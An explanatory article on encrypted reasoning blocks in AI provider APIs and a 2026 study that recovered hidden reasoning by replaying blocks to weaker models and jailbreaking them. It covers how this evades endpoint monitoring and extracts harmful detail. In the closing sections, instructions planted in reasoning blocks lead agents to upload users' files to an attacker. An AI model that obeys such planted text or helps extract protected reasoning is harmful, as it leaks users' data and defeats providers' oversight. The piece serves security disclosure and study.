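# How AI providers protect model internals from extraction, and what a patch cannot undo

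## What providers hide and why it leaves their servers

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the use of large language models without handing over the models themselves. A customer's software sends text over the internet to the provider's servers, where the model generates a reply that is sent back. These exchanges follow an application programming interface (API), a published set of rules for what a program may send and what it will get in return. Providers withhold the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. They also withhold the text that the model generates before its final answer.

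Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered this second secret, the hidden reasoning, from all three companies without breaking any encryption. To understand their attack, the reader first needs to know why the hidden reasoning was on customers' computers.

### From a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce output, the software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. A model that starts its answer immediately therefore has no room to work through the problem first, and a wrong first step tends to stay in the answer.

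A reasoning model generates text to work through a problem before it begins the answer. In this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, it restates the question, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. Customers can usually see a short account of the trace, called a reasoning summary, instead of the trace itself.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, includes an example request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The customer's program sends the question and a model name. The server converts the text into tokens, and the model generates a trace, which presumably contains some version of Euclid's algorithm: 1071 divided by 462 leaves 147, 462 divided by 147 leaves 21, and 147 divided by 21 leaves nothing. The model then generates the visible answer, 21. If the customer has asked for a summary, a different model summarizes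 the trace. Most current Claude models leave the summary field empty by default. No setting returns the trace in readable form. The reply contains the answer, the summary or empty field, a token count, and an encrypted copy of the full trace.

That encrypted package is the reasoning block. Anthropic puts it in a field called the signature, OpenAI calls it an encrypted reasoning item, and Google calls it a thought signature.

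Customers pay for the reasoning trace whether or not they see any of it. *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide, includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The customer could read at most the other 162, about 14 percent of the billed output. OpenAI says a model usually generates between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

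### What there is to take

A model's parameters are the most valuable thing an attacker could take. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, without paying the provider or going through its filters. An API has no function that returns the parameters, and Panfilov and colleagues assume the attacker cannot access them. However, other researchers have worked out part of a model's parameters from the numerical scores that an API returned with its outputs.

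A reasoning trace is much smaller. It records how one model worked through one problem, and nobody can run a model from it. Traces are valuable to a competitor in quantity, because many thousands of them make a training set.

A trace can also contain the customer's private data, because a model that reads a user's files or a program's output may repeat parts of them, including passwords. *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 Anthropic support article, warns that reasoning blocks can hold private information that a person inspecting the transcript will not see, because the blocks are encrypted. An attacker who recovers a trace may therefore get the customer's secrets as well as the provider's.

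### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or reasoning of another, the teacher. In its plainest form the developer collects questions together with the teacher's text for each, then adjusts the student's parameters to make that text more probable. For a question q and a teacher's text of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

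−Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The sum runs over every token in the teacher's text, so each of them pulls on the student's parameters.

Suppose the teacher's text for the divisor question is only "21". Training then pushes the student towards the right number for this pair without showing how to reach it, and the student can fit the example by memorising it. If the text includes the three divisions, the student makes several easier predictions instead of one hard one, because each line follows from the line before in one simple step. The same steps work for any other pair of numbers.

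The trace also supplies more training material. A developer with only the visible text from OpenAI's specimen record would have at most 162 tokens to train on. With the trace, the figure is 1,186, about seven times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the trace's advantage, because some of those tokens belong to approaches that the model gave up, and visible answers often include explanatory steps too (the sample answer in Anthropic's divisor example begins to set out Euclid's algorithm). Experiments would be needed to measure how much a given student model gains. Still, Panfilov and colleagues describe traces as significantly more detailed and information-dense than the answers. They add that a trace can also expose techniques that the model's developer used in training, which a competitor would find hard to learn from a polished reply.

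### The reasons providers give

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it announced that users would not see the raw chain of thought. Its main reason was that it wanted to be able to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. Training the traces to comply with its content policies might make them a less accurate record of the model's reasoning, so OpenAI did not want to do that, and it did not want to show users traces without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a 2026 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green read the announcement as a hint that the encrypted blocks might contain sensitive material that the model would otherwise withhold.

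By 2026, competition had become the most prominent reason for hiding reasoning. In its current developer guide, OpenAI says that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and that its API discards reasoning items when a customer switches to a different family of models or to another organisation's account. It calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". OpenAI still raises the older concern about content in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its advice on a family of models whose traces developers can read. It tells those developers not to show raw traces to end users, because a trace may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model.

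Anthropic is the most direct of the three. In its developer guide it says only that summaries prevent misuse, but in the support article it says that it encrypts traces to prevent distillation. It describes unauthorised distillation as an industrial activity that often uses thousands of fake accounts. It also argues that a student trained this way can acquire the teacher's capabilities without the safeguards that limit their use for cyberattacks or weapons development. The account of the scale is Anthropic's own, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in preventing distillation. That interest does not make the safety argument wrong, since a student does not automatically come with the filters that the teacher's provider runs on its servers.

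Google explains the encrypted block mostly by what it does. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares it to a "save state" that lets a model resume its reasoning after a pause. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the same two motives to all three companies: protecting intellectual property and limiting information leaks. Whether those motives justify the drawbacks of hiding for users and researchers is a separate dispute.

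### Why the trace travels

A provider could keep every trace on its own servers, and OpenAI offers a version of this. Its main interface, the Responses API, stores each response for at least 30 days by default. The customer's next request can then include the previous response's ID, and the server looks up the rest, including the trace.

The alternative is a stateless interface, where the server keeps no conversation between requests. The customer's software holds the transcript and sends all of it with each request. This saves the provider the expense of storing and retrieving a very large number of unfinished conversations, and it lets software developers save, resume or move the history themselves. For some customers, the main attraction is that the provider doesn't store their conversations.

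Those customers ask for zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as not retaining a customer's prompts or the model's responses after the request has been processed. OpenAI describes customers who handle financial records, health data and confidential business plans, and who answer to regulators or clients of their own. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval for zero data retention. Without it, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

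Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI still retains images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it may hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its processing machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. Some services, including the one that stores whole conversations, aren't covered. For customers who have zero data retention, OpenAI's server treats every request as an instruction not to store the response, even if the request explicitly asks for storage, so the next request has no stored reasoning trace to cite.

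Zero-retention agreements seem to be only one reason for the stateless design, though TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* attributes the whole design to them. Anthropic's interface routinely returns the encrypted trace, with or without such an agreement, and Green in Cryptography Engineering lists zero retention as one of several cases in which the customer's software has to carry the transcript. Another is tool use, where the need for the trace is easiest to see.

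A tool is a function that the model can call and the customer's software runs. In the example in Google's *Thought Signatures*, a traveller wants the status of flight AA100 and, if the flight is late, a taxi two hours before departure. The model cannot look up the flight by itself, so it generates a trace, then a structured call to the flight-checking tool, and stops. The server finishes the request by returning the call C₁ and a reasoning block B₁. The customer's software then runs the tool and gets the result T₁, which says that the flight is delayed until noon.

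To continue, the software must send everything back. If R₁ is the original request, the second one is

R₂ = R₁ + (C₁ + B₁) + T₁.

The server decrypts B₁ and puts the trace back into the model's input so the model can continue from where it stopped. The model calls the taxi tool for 10 o'clock, and the server returns this call with a new block, B₂. Once the software has made the booking, it sends R₃ = R₂ + (C₂ + B₂) + T₂, and the model generates a reply for the traveller. This turn, from the user's message to the finished answer, took three requests. Google's current models also attach a block, B₃, to the finished answer.

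If the traveller then asks for an earlier taxi, that message starts a second turn. The software sends R₃ again, followed by the first answer and B₃, then the new message. By this point the customer's computer has stored three reasoning blocks and sent the first back to Google three times.

The provider could discard the traces between requests. The model would then have a record of its tool call and the result, but not the reasoning that led to the call, and it would have to work out its plan again. This hardly matters for a short task, but the repeated work adds up for an agent, a model that works through a long task with many tool calls. Anthropic warns that dropping the blocks that hold the reasoning can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. Providers therefore insist on the blocks to varying degrees. Google's Gemini 3 models reject a request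 that lacks a required block from the current turn. Anthropic requires the blocks during tool use and recommends sending back those from earlier turns too. Recent models often still use the older traces. By default, OpenAI gives its GPT-5.6 models the available reasoning from earlier turns, while its previous models received only reasoning from the current turn.

The trace has to survive between requests, and a stateless interface leaves only the customer's side to store it. Sending it as plain text would give every customer, including competitors with an account, what the provider wants to hide. Encryption lets the customer's software carry the trace without reading it. TechTalks compares this to a web browser carrying an encrypted cookie that only the website can open. Encryption also lets the server detect whether someone has altered a block. Google Cloud sets no expiry date on its blocks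 so that customers can save a conversation and resume it later. A copy of the encrypted trace therefore lasts as long as anyone keeps the file.

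## How reasoning blocks are encrypted and what the encryption did not check

Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the recipient detect any change to it. Reasoning blocks need this detection as well as secrecy, because a model would continue from an altered trace as if it were its own earlier reasoning.

As of July 2026, no provider had described in detail how it encrypts reasoning blocks, according to Panfilov and colleagues. Outsiders have learned most of what they know by sending blocks back to the servers, altered or in unusual places, and watching for errors.

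### How a server encrypts a trace and checks it later

To encrypt a trace, the server combines four inputs. The key, K, is a secret number that never leaves the provider. The nonce, N, is a number used only once, so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results. The plaintext, P, is the trace itself. The associated data, A, stays readable but must be the same at decryption for the server to accept the message. For a reasoning block, it could be a format version or a model name.

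The calculation produces a ciphertext, C, which is an unreadable string about as long as the trace. It also produces a tag, T, a short number that nobody can compute without the key:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P).

The customer's software receives N, A, C and T, and later sends them back. The server then uses its key to calculate the tag afresh and compares the result with the tag in the block. Its rule is to

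accept the block if and only if Tag(K, N, A, C) = T.

If the tags match, the server decrypts C and recovers the trace. Otherwise it returns an error. Changing even one character of the ciphertext requires a new tag. Someone without the key who guesses a 16-byte tag at random has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right (2¹²⁸ is roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros).

The nonce can be public, but it must not repeat under the same key. In GCM, one of the most widely used schemes, a repeated nonce can reveal information about both messages and help an attacker forge a tag.

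### What the blocks look like from outside

Matthew Green was setting up an AI agent to work with Claude when he got an error about the signature in a reasoning block. He spent a weekend finding out why a reasoning block would have a signature, and published the results in Cryptography Engineering on 29 May 2026.

He concluded that the blocks contained authenticated ciphertext because they were longer when the model reasoned more, and because any change to the random-looking part caused an error when he sent the block back. The rest of his description involves more guesswork.

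For OpenAI, Green assumed that the blocks follow Fernet, a public standard for encrypted tokens. A Fernet token begins with a version number and its creation time, followed by a random starting value, the ciphertext and a tag. Green called his diagram partly a guess, but a sample block that the software developer Simon Willison posted on 11 August 2026 supports the assumption. The block's first twelve characters, gAAAAABqe6Gj, decode to Fernet's version number and a creation time of 22:26 UTC on the day of the post. The item's ID also contains a number that, read as a time, is three seconds earlier, so the match is very unlikely to be chance.

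Fernet has no field for associated data. If OpenAI uses standard Fernet, any information about the account or conversation has to be either inside the encrypted text or outside the token.

Anthropic's blocks are more complicated, with several unreadable fields. In Cryptography Engineering, Green reports that he got an error whenever he changed one of these fields or swapped it for a field from another block, but he could change everything else. The server therefore seems to check the unreadable fields together. Despite the name "signature", he found no sign of a digital signature, which is a proof of origin that anyone can check with a public key. Anthropic doesn't need one, because its own servers do the checking.

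The nonces in these blocks are 12 bytes long, which suggested to Green that Anthropic uses GCM or ChaCha, another common cipher. He thought 12 bytes was probably a bit too short. If a server picks 12-byte nonces at random, the probability that at least two of q blocks have the same nonce is about

q² / 2⁹⁷.

For a trillion blocks, the chance of a repeated nonce is about 1 in 160,000. A provider that uses one key for all its customers reaches that many blocks per key much sooner than one that gives each customer a key. Whether Anthropic picks its nonces at random is not public. The attacks by Panfilov and colleagues did not need a repeated nonce.

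Panfilov and colleagues add that, depending on the provider, a block can have a header with the model's name, the block type, a version number and a key ID. Neither they nor Green found a way to read or alter a block by attacking the cryptography.

### An unchanged block in the wrong conversation

Suppose a customer called Ana asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The server encrypts the trace under the key K and returns the block

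B = (N, A, C, T), where A = "reasoning block, format 1".

The next day Ben, who has a different account, asks for a soup recipe. His software puts Ana's block, unchanged, into the conversation history it sends with his question. The server takes N, A and C from the block and calculates Tag(K, N, A, C). Every input is the same as it was for Ana, so the result is again T, and the server accepts the block. It then decrypts the trace, and the model's input for Ben's request includes some of Ana's arithmetic.

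The check has worked correctly. A matching tag proves that someone with the key made the block and that nobody has changed it since. *Thinking encryption*, part of the AWS guide to Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using Claude and other models, says the signature field is meant to verify that Claude generated the thinking blocks. Ana's block would pass that test in Ben's conversation, because the model did generate it.

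A replay is the reuse of an unaltered encrypted message in a place it was not made for. Associated data can prevent this only if the server takes that data from the current request. Suppose the associated data, A, had to include the account name. If Ben sent a block made for Ana's account, the server would calculate the tag with "Ben" in place of "Ana", get a different number and reject the block.

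If the server instead copies the label A from the block, a matching tag shows only that nobody has changed the label. Even if a header named the model that made the block and the tag protected that name from tampering, the block would still work with another model unless the server compared the name in the header with the name of the model receiving the block. Panfilov and colleagues describe the flaw similarly, saying that the encryption authenticated the content of a block but not the context in which the model produced it or a customer later used it.

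The server also cannot reject a block just because it has received it before, since ordinary software resends the same block in successive requests, as in the delayed flight example. Any design that ties a block to its context has to allow for this reuse.

Panfilov and colleagues point out that portable blocks also let a customer switch models during a conversation, and let a provider reroute a request to another model, without losing the earlier reasoning. They infer that most providers chose broad compatibility because it was simpler than limiting each block to one conversation and one model.

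### Green's replay tests

Green tested whether the real servers would accept blocks outside their original context. He first resent older, unmodified blocks within the same session, then moved blocks to a different session, and got no error either time. OpenAI and Anthropic also both accepted blocks from one account's session when he sent them from another account. At OpenAI he could also send a block made by one model to a different model, but he wrote in Cryptography Engineering that the Claude models "got fussy about this".

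If the server returns no error, it probably decrypted the block, but it could have then dropped the trace instead of passing it to the model. Green therefore looked for signs of the old reasoning in the new answers. Most of the time he found none, and the results varied widely between models.

In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session, and Green put the resulting block into a new session on a different account. The model then produced the same number without being prompted for it. This is good evidence that some replayed traces reached the model, but it doesn't show how often they did.

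Green could not reliably read hidden text this way. If he had told the model in the first session not to reveal a piece of data, it mostly kept withholding the data after he moved the block. Panfilov and colleagues later recovered whole traces by a different method.

Replaying a reasoning block can cause trouble even if the attacker never reads the trace. Green gives the example of a company that builds a chatbot on a provider's API. If the company's software lets users insert structured data into the conversation, a malicious user could add a reasoning block from elsewhere, and the model might treat it as its own earlier reasoning. He advises developers to filter what users send.

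### The evidence for a single global key

Green inferred from the replays between accounts that each provider was probably using one global key for all its reasoning blocks. If every account had its own key, the server would have made Ana's tag with K₁ and checked it in Ben's session with K₂, and the check would almost certainly have failed.

The tests do not quite prove this. A server could have many keys and use the key ID in a block's header to find the right one. If it didn't check who sent the block, it would accept Ana's block in Ben's session even if each of them had a separate key.

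The number of keys matters more if one is stolen. Green noted that if the provider uses a single key and rarely changes it, everyone's encrypted reasoning depends on the same secret. This includes the reasoning of customers with zero data retention.

Panfilov and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Green, writing that providers "appear to be using a single global key". In their summary for the security company Snyk, they call this confirmed but keep the word "appear". Willison states as fact that all models in a family used the same key. None of them cites a provider's statement, so the global key remains an inference from how the servers behaved.

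An earlier fault at Anthropic fits the inference. On 23 January 2026, customers got invalid-signature errors when they mixed Claude traffic between Bedrock, Google's Vertex service and Anthropic's own API. In *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised customers to use one platform while its engineers worked on a fix, which they completed that morning. Replies from the affected hours could still cause errors if a customer later sent them to a different platform. Since Anthropic treated the errors as a fault, blocks from one platform must normally have worked on the others. The three platforms therefore probably shared a key, or at least had access to the same set of keys.

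The evidence from OpenAI is harder to reconcile. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) published an incident report in February on LiteLLM, their software for sending requests to many models. When LiteLLM spread one conversation over API keys that belonged to different organisations, OpenAI's server rejected the reasoning blocks. According to the error message, the organisation's ID in the encrypted content did not match. A user in the OpenAI community forum thread *Codex App* got the same error after reaching a usage limit and switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key.

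So OpenAI checked at least one piece of context in at least some cases, but in May Green moved blocks between OpenAI accounts without getting an error. Both of his accounts may have belonged to the same organisation, or OpenAI may have dropped the check or applied it only to some kinds of request. Panfilov and colleagues later recovered reasoning from OpenAI blocks that strangers had published, which shared membership of an organisation cannot explain.

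The February errors are also consistent with a global key. If the blocks are standard Fernet tokens, the organisation's ID has to be inside the encrypted text, so the server could report a mismatch only after decrypting one organisation's block while serving another. If each organisation had its own key, that decryption would probably have failed, leaving the server no ID to compare.

### Which models could use which blocks

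Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of compatibility. Compatibility across sessions lets a customer reorder reasoning blocks within a conversation or reuse them in a later one. This helps customers edit or shorten a history, but it also lets an attacker fabricate one. Compatibility across users means one customer's blocks work in another customer's requests, so a stranger who finds a block can use it. Compatibility across models means one model can use a block that another produced.

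Panfilov and colleagues present these as steps, each more permissive than the last. Green's results for Claude show that the second step can occur without the third, since his blocks worked across accounts but apparently not across models.

In July 2026 Panfilov and colleagues tested six models from each provider. They tried reasoning blocks from each model with all six, including the model that made them, for 36 pairings per provider. They counted a success only if the receiving model interacted with the reasoning in the block, which is a stricter test than checking whether the server returned an error.

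| Provider | Models tested | Result | Successful pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could use every block, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's | 31 of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | The three GPT-5.6 models could use every block; each older model could use only its own | 21 of 36 |
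| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | Every model could use every block | 36 of 36 |

Google's result had an exception outside these six models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not interact with reasoning from the older 2.5 series, although Gemini Robotics 1.6 did.

The exception for Fable 5 was one-way. It could use blocks from the five other Claude models, but they could not use its blocks. If Fable 5 had only its own key, it could not have used theirs either. The results in the table are consistent with three other explanations, and don't show which is right. Anthropic may have encrypted Fable 5's blocks under a new key while still letting that model's servers use the old one. It may instead have compared the name of the model that made a block with the name of the model receiving it. Or the servers may have decrypted Fable 5's blocks and dropped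 the reasoning before it reached the other models.

OpenAI's results have a similar pattern. A customer could move a conversation from an older model to GPT-5.6 and keep the reasoning, but not the other way around. The older models could not use each other's blocks either. This could happen even if all six models shared one key. The key determines which blocks a server can decrypt, but after the tag matches, the server can apply other rules to decide which of those blocks a model receives.

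The July tests differ most from Green's in their results for Claude. Green had trouble moving blocks between Claude models in May. In July, all 25 possible transfers from one Claude model to a different one worked, excluding those of Fable 5's blocks. Green does not name the Claude models he tried, so he may have used a different set. Anthropic may also have changed its servers between the two tests.

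A block's effect may also depend on where it sits in the conversation history, because Panfilov and colleagues found that some models ignore reasoning from earlier turns. Their result is the better guide to how Claude behaved in July, because they named the models and tested whether those models used the reasoning. By then, anyone with an API account could give a trace from Opus 4.8 to Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model with weaker safeguards against revealing it.

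## How hidden reasoning was recovered without breaking the encryption

When a customer sends an encrypted reasoning block back, the server decrypts it and puts the reasoning trace into the model's input as ordinary text. The encryption hides the trace from the customer but not from the model. The customer also chooses what else goes into the request, including instructions. After decryption, the trace stays secret only if the model does not repeat it or a filter blocks the answer.

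Developers train models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but they do not protect every model equally well. Panfilov and colleagues traced the leak to this unevenness in their paper of 10 August 2026. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have strong safeguards against revealing their reasoning. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are cheaper and faster, and developers often give such models weaker safeguards. The servers would decrypt a strong model's block for a weak model from the same company, so an attacker only had to get past the safeguards of the weakest model that could use the trace.

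For Opus 4.8, that was Haiku 4.5. The main recovery test does not include Fable 5, whose traces no other Claude model could use.

### The decoding step

A decoder model is one that accepts another model's reasoning block and that a user can induce to repeat the contents. In their summary for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues give an example with two requests. In the first, a customer asks Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The model answers 5003, since the number is 1627 × 5003, and the server returns this answer with a reasoning block.

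In the second request, the customer sends the unchanged block to Haiku 4.5 and asks it to write out the reasoning. The customer doesn't need a key or a forged tag, because the server accepts the block and adds the reasoning to Haiku's input. Haiku then repeats the reasoning as an ordinary answer, including the failed attempts to divide by 3, 7, 11, 13 and 17.

The request to the decoder is a jailbreak, meaning it is worded to get around the model's training to refuse. For Claude, one fixed wording worked on every trace in the main test. GPT-5.6 Luna required different wordings for different blocks, repeated attempts, and ways around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. Panfilov and colleagues chose Luna because it was the least capable model that could use traces from all the earlier GPT models. For Google, they chose Gemini Robotics 1.6, which could use traces from both the 2.5 and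 3 series.

An attacker could also ask the strong model for its reasoning directly, but would then have to get past the model's stronger training and the provider's filters, which look for suspicious requests or for passages from the trace in the answer. A weaker decoder makes extraction easier, but strong models can also leak. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attacks in an internal OpenAI test extracted reasoning from earlier prompts 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the July experiments. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning at best "semi-hidden" because some model always has to read it, and no developer has shown that a model will refuse every attempt to extract it.

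### Measuring how much came back

Panfilov and colleagues could not compare the recovered text with the originals, because only the providers have those. They compared lengths instead. They gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and noted how many reasoning tokens the provider reported for each answer. After decoding a trace, they sent the recovered text as ordinary input to the model that had produced the original, and noted how many tokens the provider counted this time. They used the same model for both counts because two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For each trace, they then calculated

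r = tokens in the recovered text / reasoning tokens billed.

If r is 1, the recovered text is as long as the original. The method relies on accurate token counts from the provider. Panfilov and colleagues assume the counts are accurate because customers pay by the token.

The charts in their summary for Snyk cover 17 models (six from Anthropic, six from OpenAI and five from Google), with 120 problems each, or about 2,000 traces in total. The median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82 to 89 percent of traces came within 5 percent of their original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries the providers show customers.

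These results are good evidence that the decoder models were using the real traces. Trace lengths vary by thousands of tokens between problems, so if Haiku 4.5 had ignored the block and made up its reasoning, it would rarely have matched the length of Opus 4.8's trace. In the Claude version of the attack, Haiku received only the block, without the original question.

The test is less informative about long traces because it limited generation to 12,000 tokens, and the charts show a cluster of traces at that limit. Traces for hard problems can be much longer, and a decoder might make more mistakes on them. Between 11 and 18 percent of the traces in the test also fell outside the 5 percent band.

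### Why a matching length does not prove a perfect copy

A decoder model generates a copy of the trace one token at a time, as it would any other answer, rather than decrypting it. It can therefore skip a sentence, reword it or correct an apparent mistake. If the original trace contains "462 divided by 147 leaves 21" and the decoder writes "leaves 12", the copy is wrong but probably the same length. A decoder could also drop a paragraph in one place and repeat one elsewhere.

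Even a very accurate decoder would make some mistakes in a long trace. If it gets each token wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that it copies all n tokens correctly is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the decoders made one mistake per 10,000 tokens, about 70 percent of 12,000-token traces would contain at least one mistake, and the ratio r could still be 1.00 for all of them. The decoders' true error rate is unknown.

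*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) also found that similar token counts can hide different kinds of work in programming tasks. When models wrote new code, most of their reasoning went into planning and checking, but when they fixed bugs, most of it went into finding the fault and planning the repair. Similar wording doesn't prove copying either. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) had open models generate fresh reasoning and found that its wording overlapped substantially with that of the same models' native traces.

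Researchers can check recovered text properly on open models, whose traces they can read. *EchoCoT* (2026), which tests a different extraction method, scores recovered text by its token overlap with the true trace. On three open models, it also compared the recovered text with a summary of the trace. Overlap with the summary was a more reliable guide to the true score when the recovered text was about the right length. Length is therefore useful evidence when combined with a check of the content.

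An experiment by Panfilov and colleagues gives some evidence that the recovered text reflects the content of the hidden reasoning. They told GPT-5 to pick an obscure topic in chemistry, work through it privately and answer only "Ready". The text that Luna produced from the block went through several named reactions, with a worked example, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned any of them. Its length also matched the number of tokens billed. Luna could have invented the chemistry, but then the matching length would have been a coincidence.

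Panfilov and colleagues also tested their decoding on ClawBench, a set of online tasks in which each agent acts for the same fictional person, Alex Green, so they knew some of the correct details. They decoded the reasoning from 75 published runs by Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5. Green's name, street address and email appeared in both models' decoded traces, but a password or session token appeared only in those from Opus 4.7. A missing detail is not necessarily a decoding failure, because the model may not have mentioned it in its reasoning. The correct details show that decoding can recover exact strings, but not that the text around them is also exact.

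Some other traces came out in Chinese, Russian or Japanese, and Panfilov and colleagues could not tell whether the original model had reasoned in that language or the decoder had switched to it. Either explanation is plausible because the conversations were in the same languages.

Panfilov and colleagues seem to have recovered most traces nearly in full, with an unknown number of small errors. They make stronger claims in their paper's abstract, where they say the decoder outputs the trace verbatim, and in their summary for Snyk, where they say readers can treat the recovered text as the original. The evidence better fits their more cautious account in the paper's discussion of its limits, where they acknowledge that they cannot verify every token without the original traces.

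How much those errors matter depends on what an attacker wants. A competitor who trains a model on thousands of traces can probably tolerate a few wrong words in each, but a single wrong character makes a recovered password useless.

Panfilov and colleagues also limit their findings to the models and API versions they tested in early July 2026. Outsiders can no longer repeat the main test, because the providers changed their servers after receiving the report. Anthropic described its own changes as "short-term mitigations" in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

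### What 10,000 traces would cost

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. They assume 12,000 tokens of input for each trace, which is the trace itself, and another 12,000 tokens of output for the copy. That makes 120 million tokens in each direction. Haiku's standard prices are $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the total is

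120 × $1 + 120 × $5 = $120 + $600 = $720,

or 7.2 cents per trace.

This estimate covers one successful attempt per trace. If every trace took three attempts, the cost would rise to $2,160. The method for Luna involved repeated attempts, so the estimate does not apply directly to OpenAI. However, most traces are shorter than 12,000 tokens and would cost less to decode.

The larger expense is likely to be the strong model, because an attacker who wants 10,000 new traces from Opus 4.8 has to pay that model's higher prices for the original reasoning. An attacker who finds the blocks in other people's published session logs avoids this cost, because those people have already paid for the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $30,000 on API credits for the whole project, including decoding hundreds of thousands of blocks from public logs.

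The estimate covers only the cost of a training set. In *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, an article for the Japanese technology site ASCII, Raymond (2026) notes that the researchers did not show that anyone could use the stolen traces to build a model as good as the leading ones. To build a competitive model, a developer would also need a capable student model, the computing power to train it and well-chosen problems. But at 7.2 cents per trace, the cost of decoding would not deter a company that can afford the training.

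### What monitoring at the strong model can miss

Providers look for distillation partly by monitoring requests to their best models. They can detect someone who repeatedly asks Opus 4.8, from many accounts, to reveal its reasoning. With a decoder model, the request to reveal the reasoning goes to Haiku 4.5 instead, and Opus 4.8 receives only a programming problem, which many legitimate customers also send.

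An attacker who takes the blocks from public logs sends nothing to Opus 4.8. The person who published the log made the original request, perhaps months earlier and for an ordinary reason. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn that monitoring only the strong model's endpoint, the address where customers send requests for that model, may never detect the extraction.

The provider might still detect some of these attacks. An attacker who needs 10,000 new traces still has to send 10,000 questions to the strong model, and the provider might notice how many there are or how similar they are. The provider also runs the weaker model, so it could check whether the same block arrives there in many unrelated sessions. However, it would have to treat its cheapest model as a route to the hidden reasoning of its best one, and Panfilov and colleagues describe the monitoring of such models as weaker.

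### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

Providers also rely on hiding the trace to keep some dangerous material from users. Developers train models to leave harmful information out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning, so a model may work through a harmful subject and then give a harmless answer. Training the reasoning in the same way could make the traces less useful for monitoring, which was OpenAI's main concern when it introduced o1.

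Panfilov and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They took a request about car theft from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. They reworded it so that Opus 4.8 would reason about the subject at length but answer only with advice for car makers. The answer was safe, so a filter that checked only the answer would have no reason to block it. They then decoded the reasoning block with Haiku 4.5. The recovered text named vulnerable car makes and described weaknesses that thieves could use.

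This single example doesn't show how often the method would work. It also doesn't show how much an attacker would gain in a more dangerous field, because some of the weaknesses in the trace were already well known. A model that recognises a request as dangerous may refuse early and leave little detail in its trace. Some of the details may also have come from the decoder, which can add material of its own, and Panfilov and colleagues had no original to compare its output with. But the example does show a gap in any safeguard that checks only visible answers. Panfilov and colleagues see this as an argument for encryption, because encryption lets a model consider harmful information without passing it on to the user.

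### Instructions hidden in a block

An attacker can also use the same compatibility to put text into a conversation. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model acts on it. Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant the instruction in a reasoning block, as Green had warned in May.

The attacker cannot forge a block, but can give the instruction to one of the provider's models, which repeats it in its reasoning as its own plan. The server encrypts this reasoning as usual and returns a valid block. The attacker can then insert the block into a saved session and publish the session.

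A researcher may resume a session that someone else has published because a long agent run can be expensive to repeat. The researcher can read the visible conversation but not the reasoning blocks, one of which may have been planted. When the software sends the history to the provider, the server decrypts the planted block along with the genuine ones.

In the first demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues told o4-mini to upload a copy of every PowerPoint file it worked on to an outside server, describing this as a backup. They put the resulting block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, then asked for a script to add a thank-you slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

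The second demonstration used a longer task, PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a language model. Panfilov and colleagues took a run by Opus 4.7 and inserted, near the end, a block from Haiku 4.5 containing a hidden instruction to keep notes on the research methods in a text file and upload it after each update. When they resumed the run, Opus 4.7 followed the instruction and uploaded the file every time it changed.

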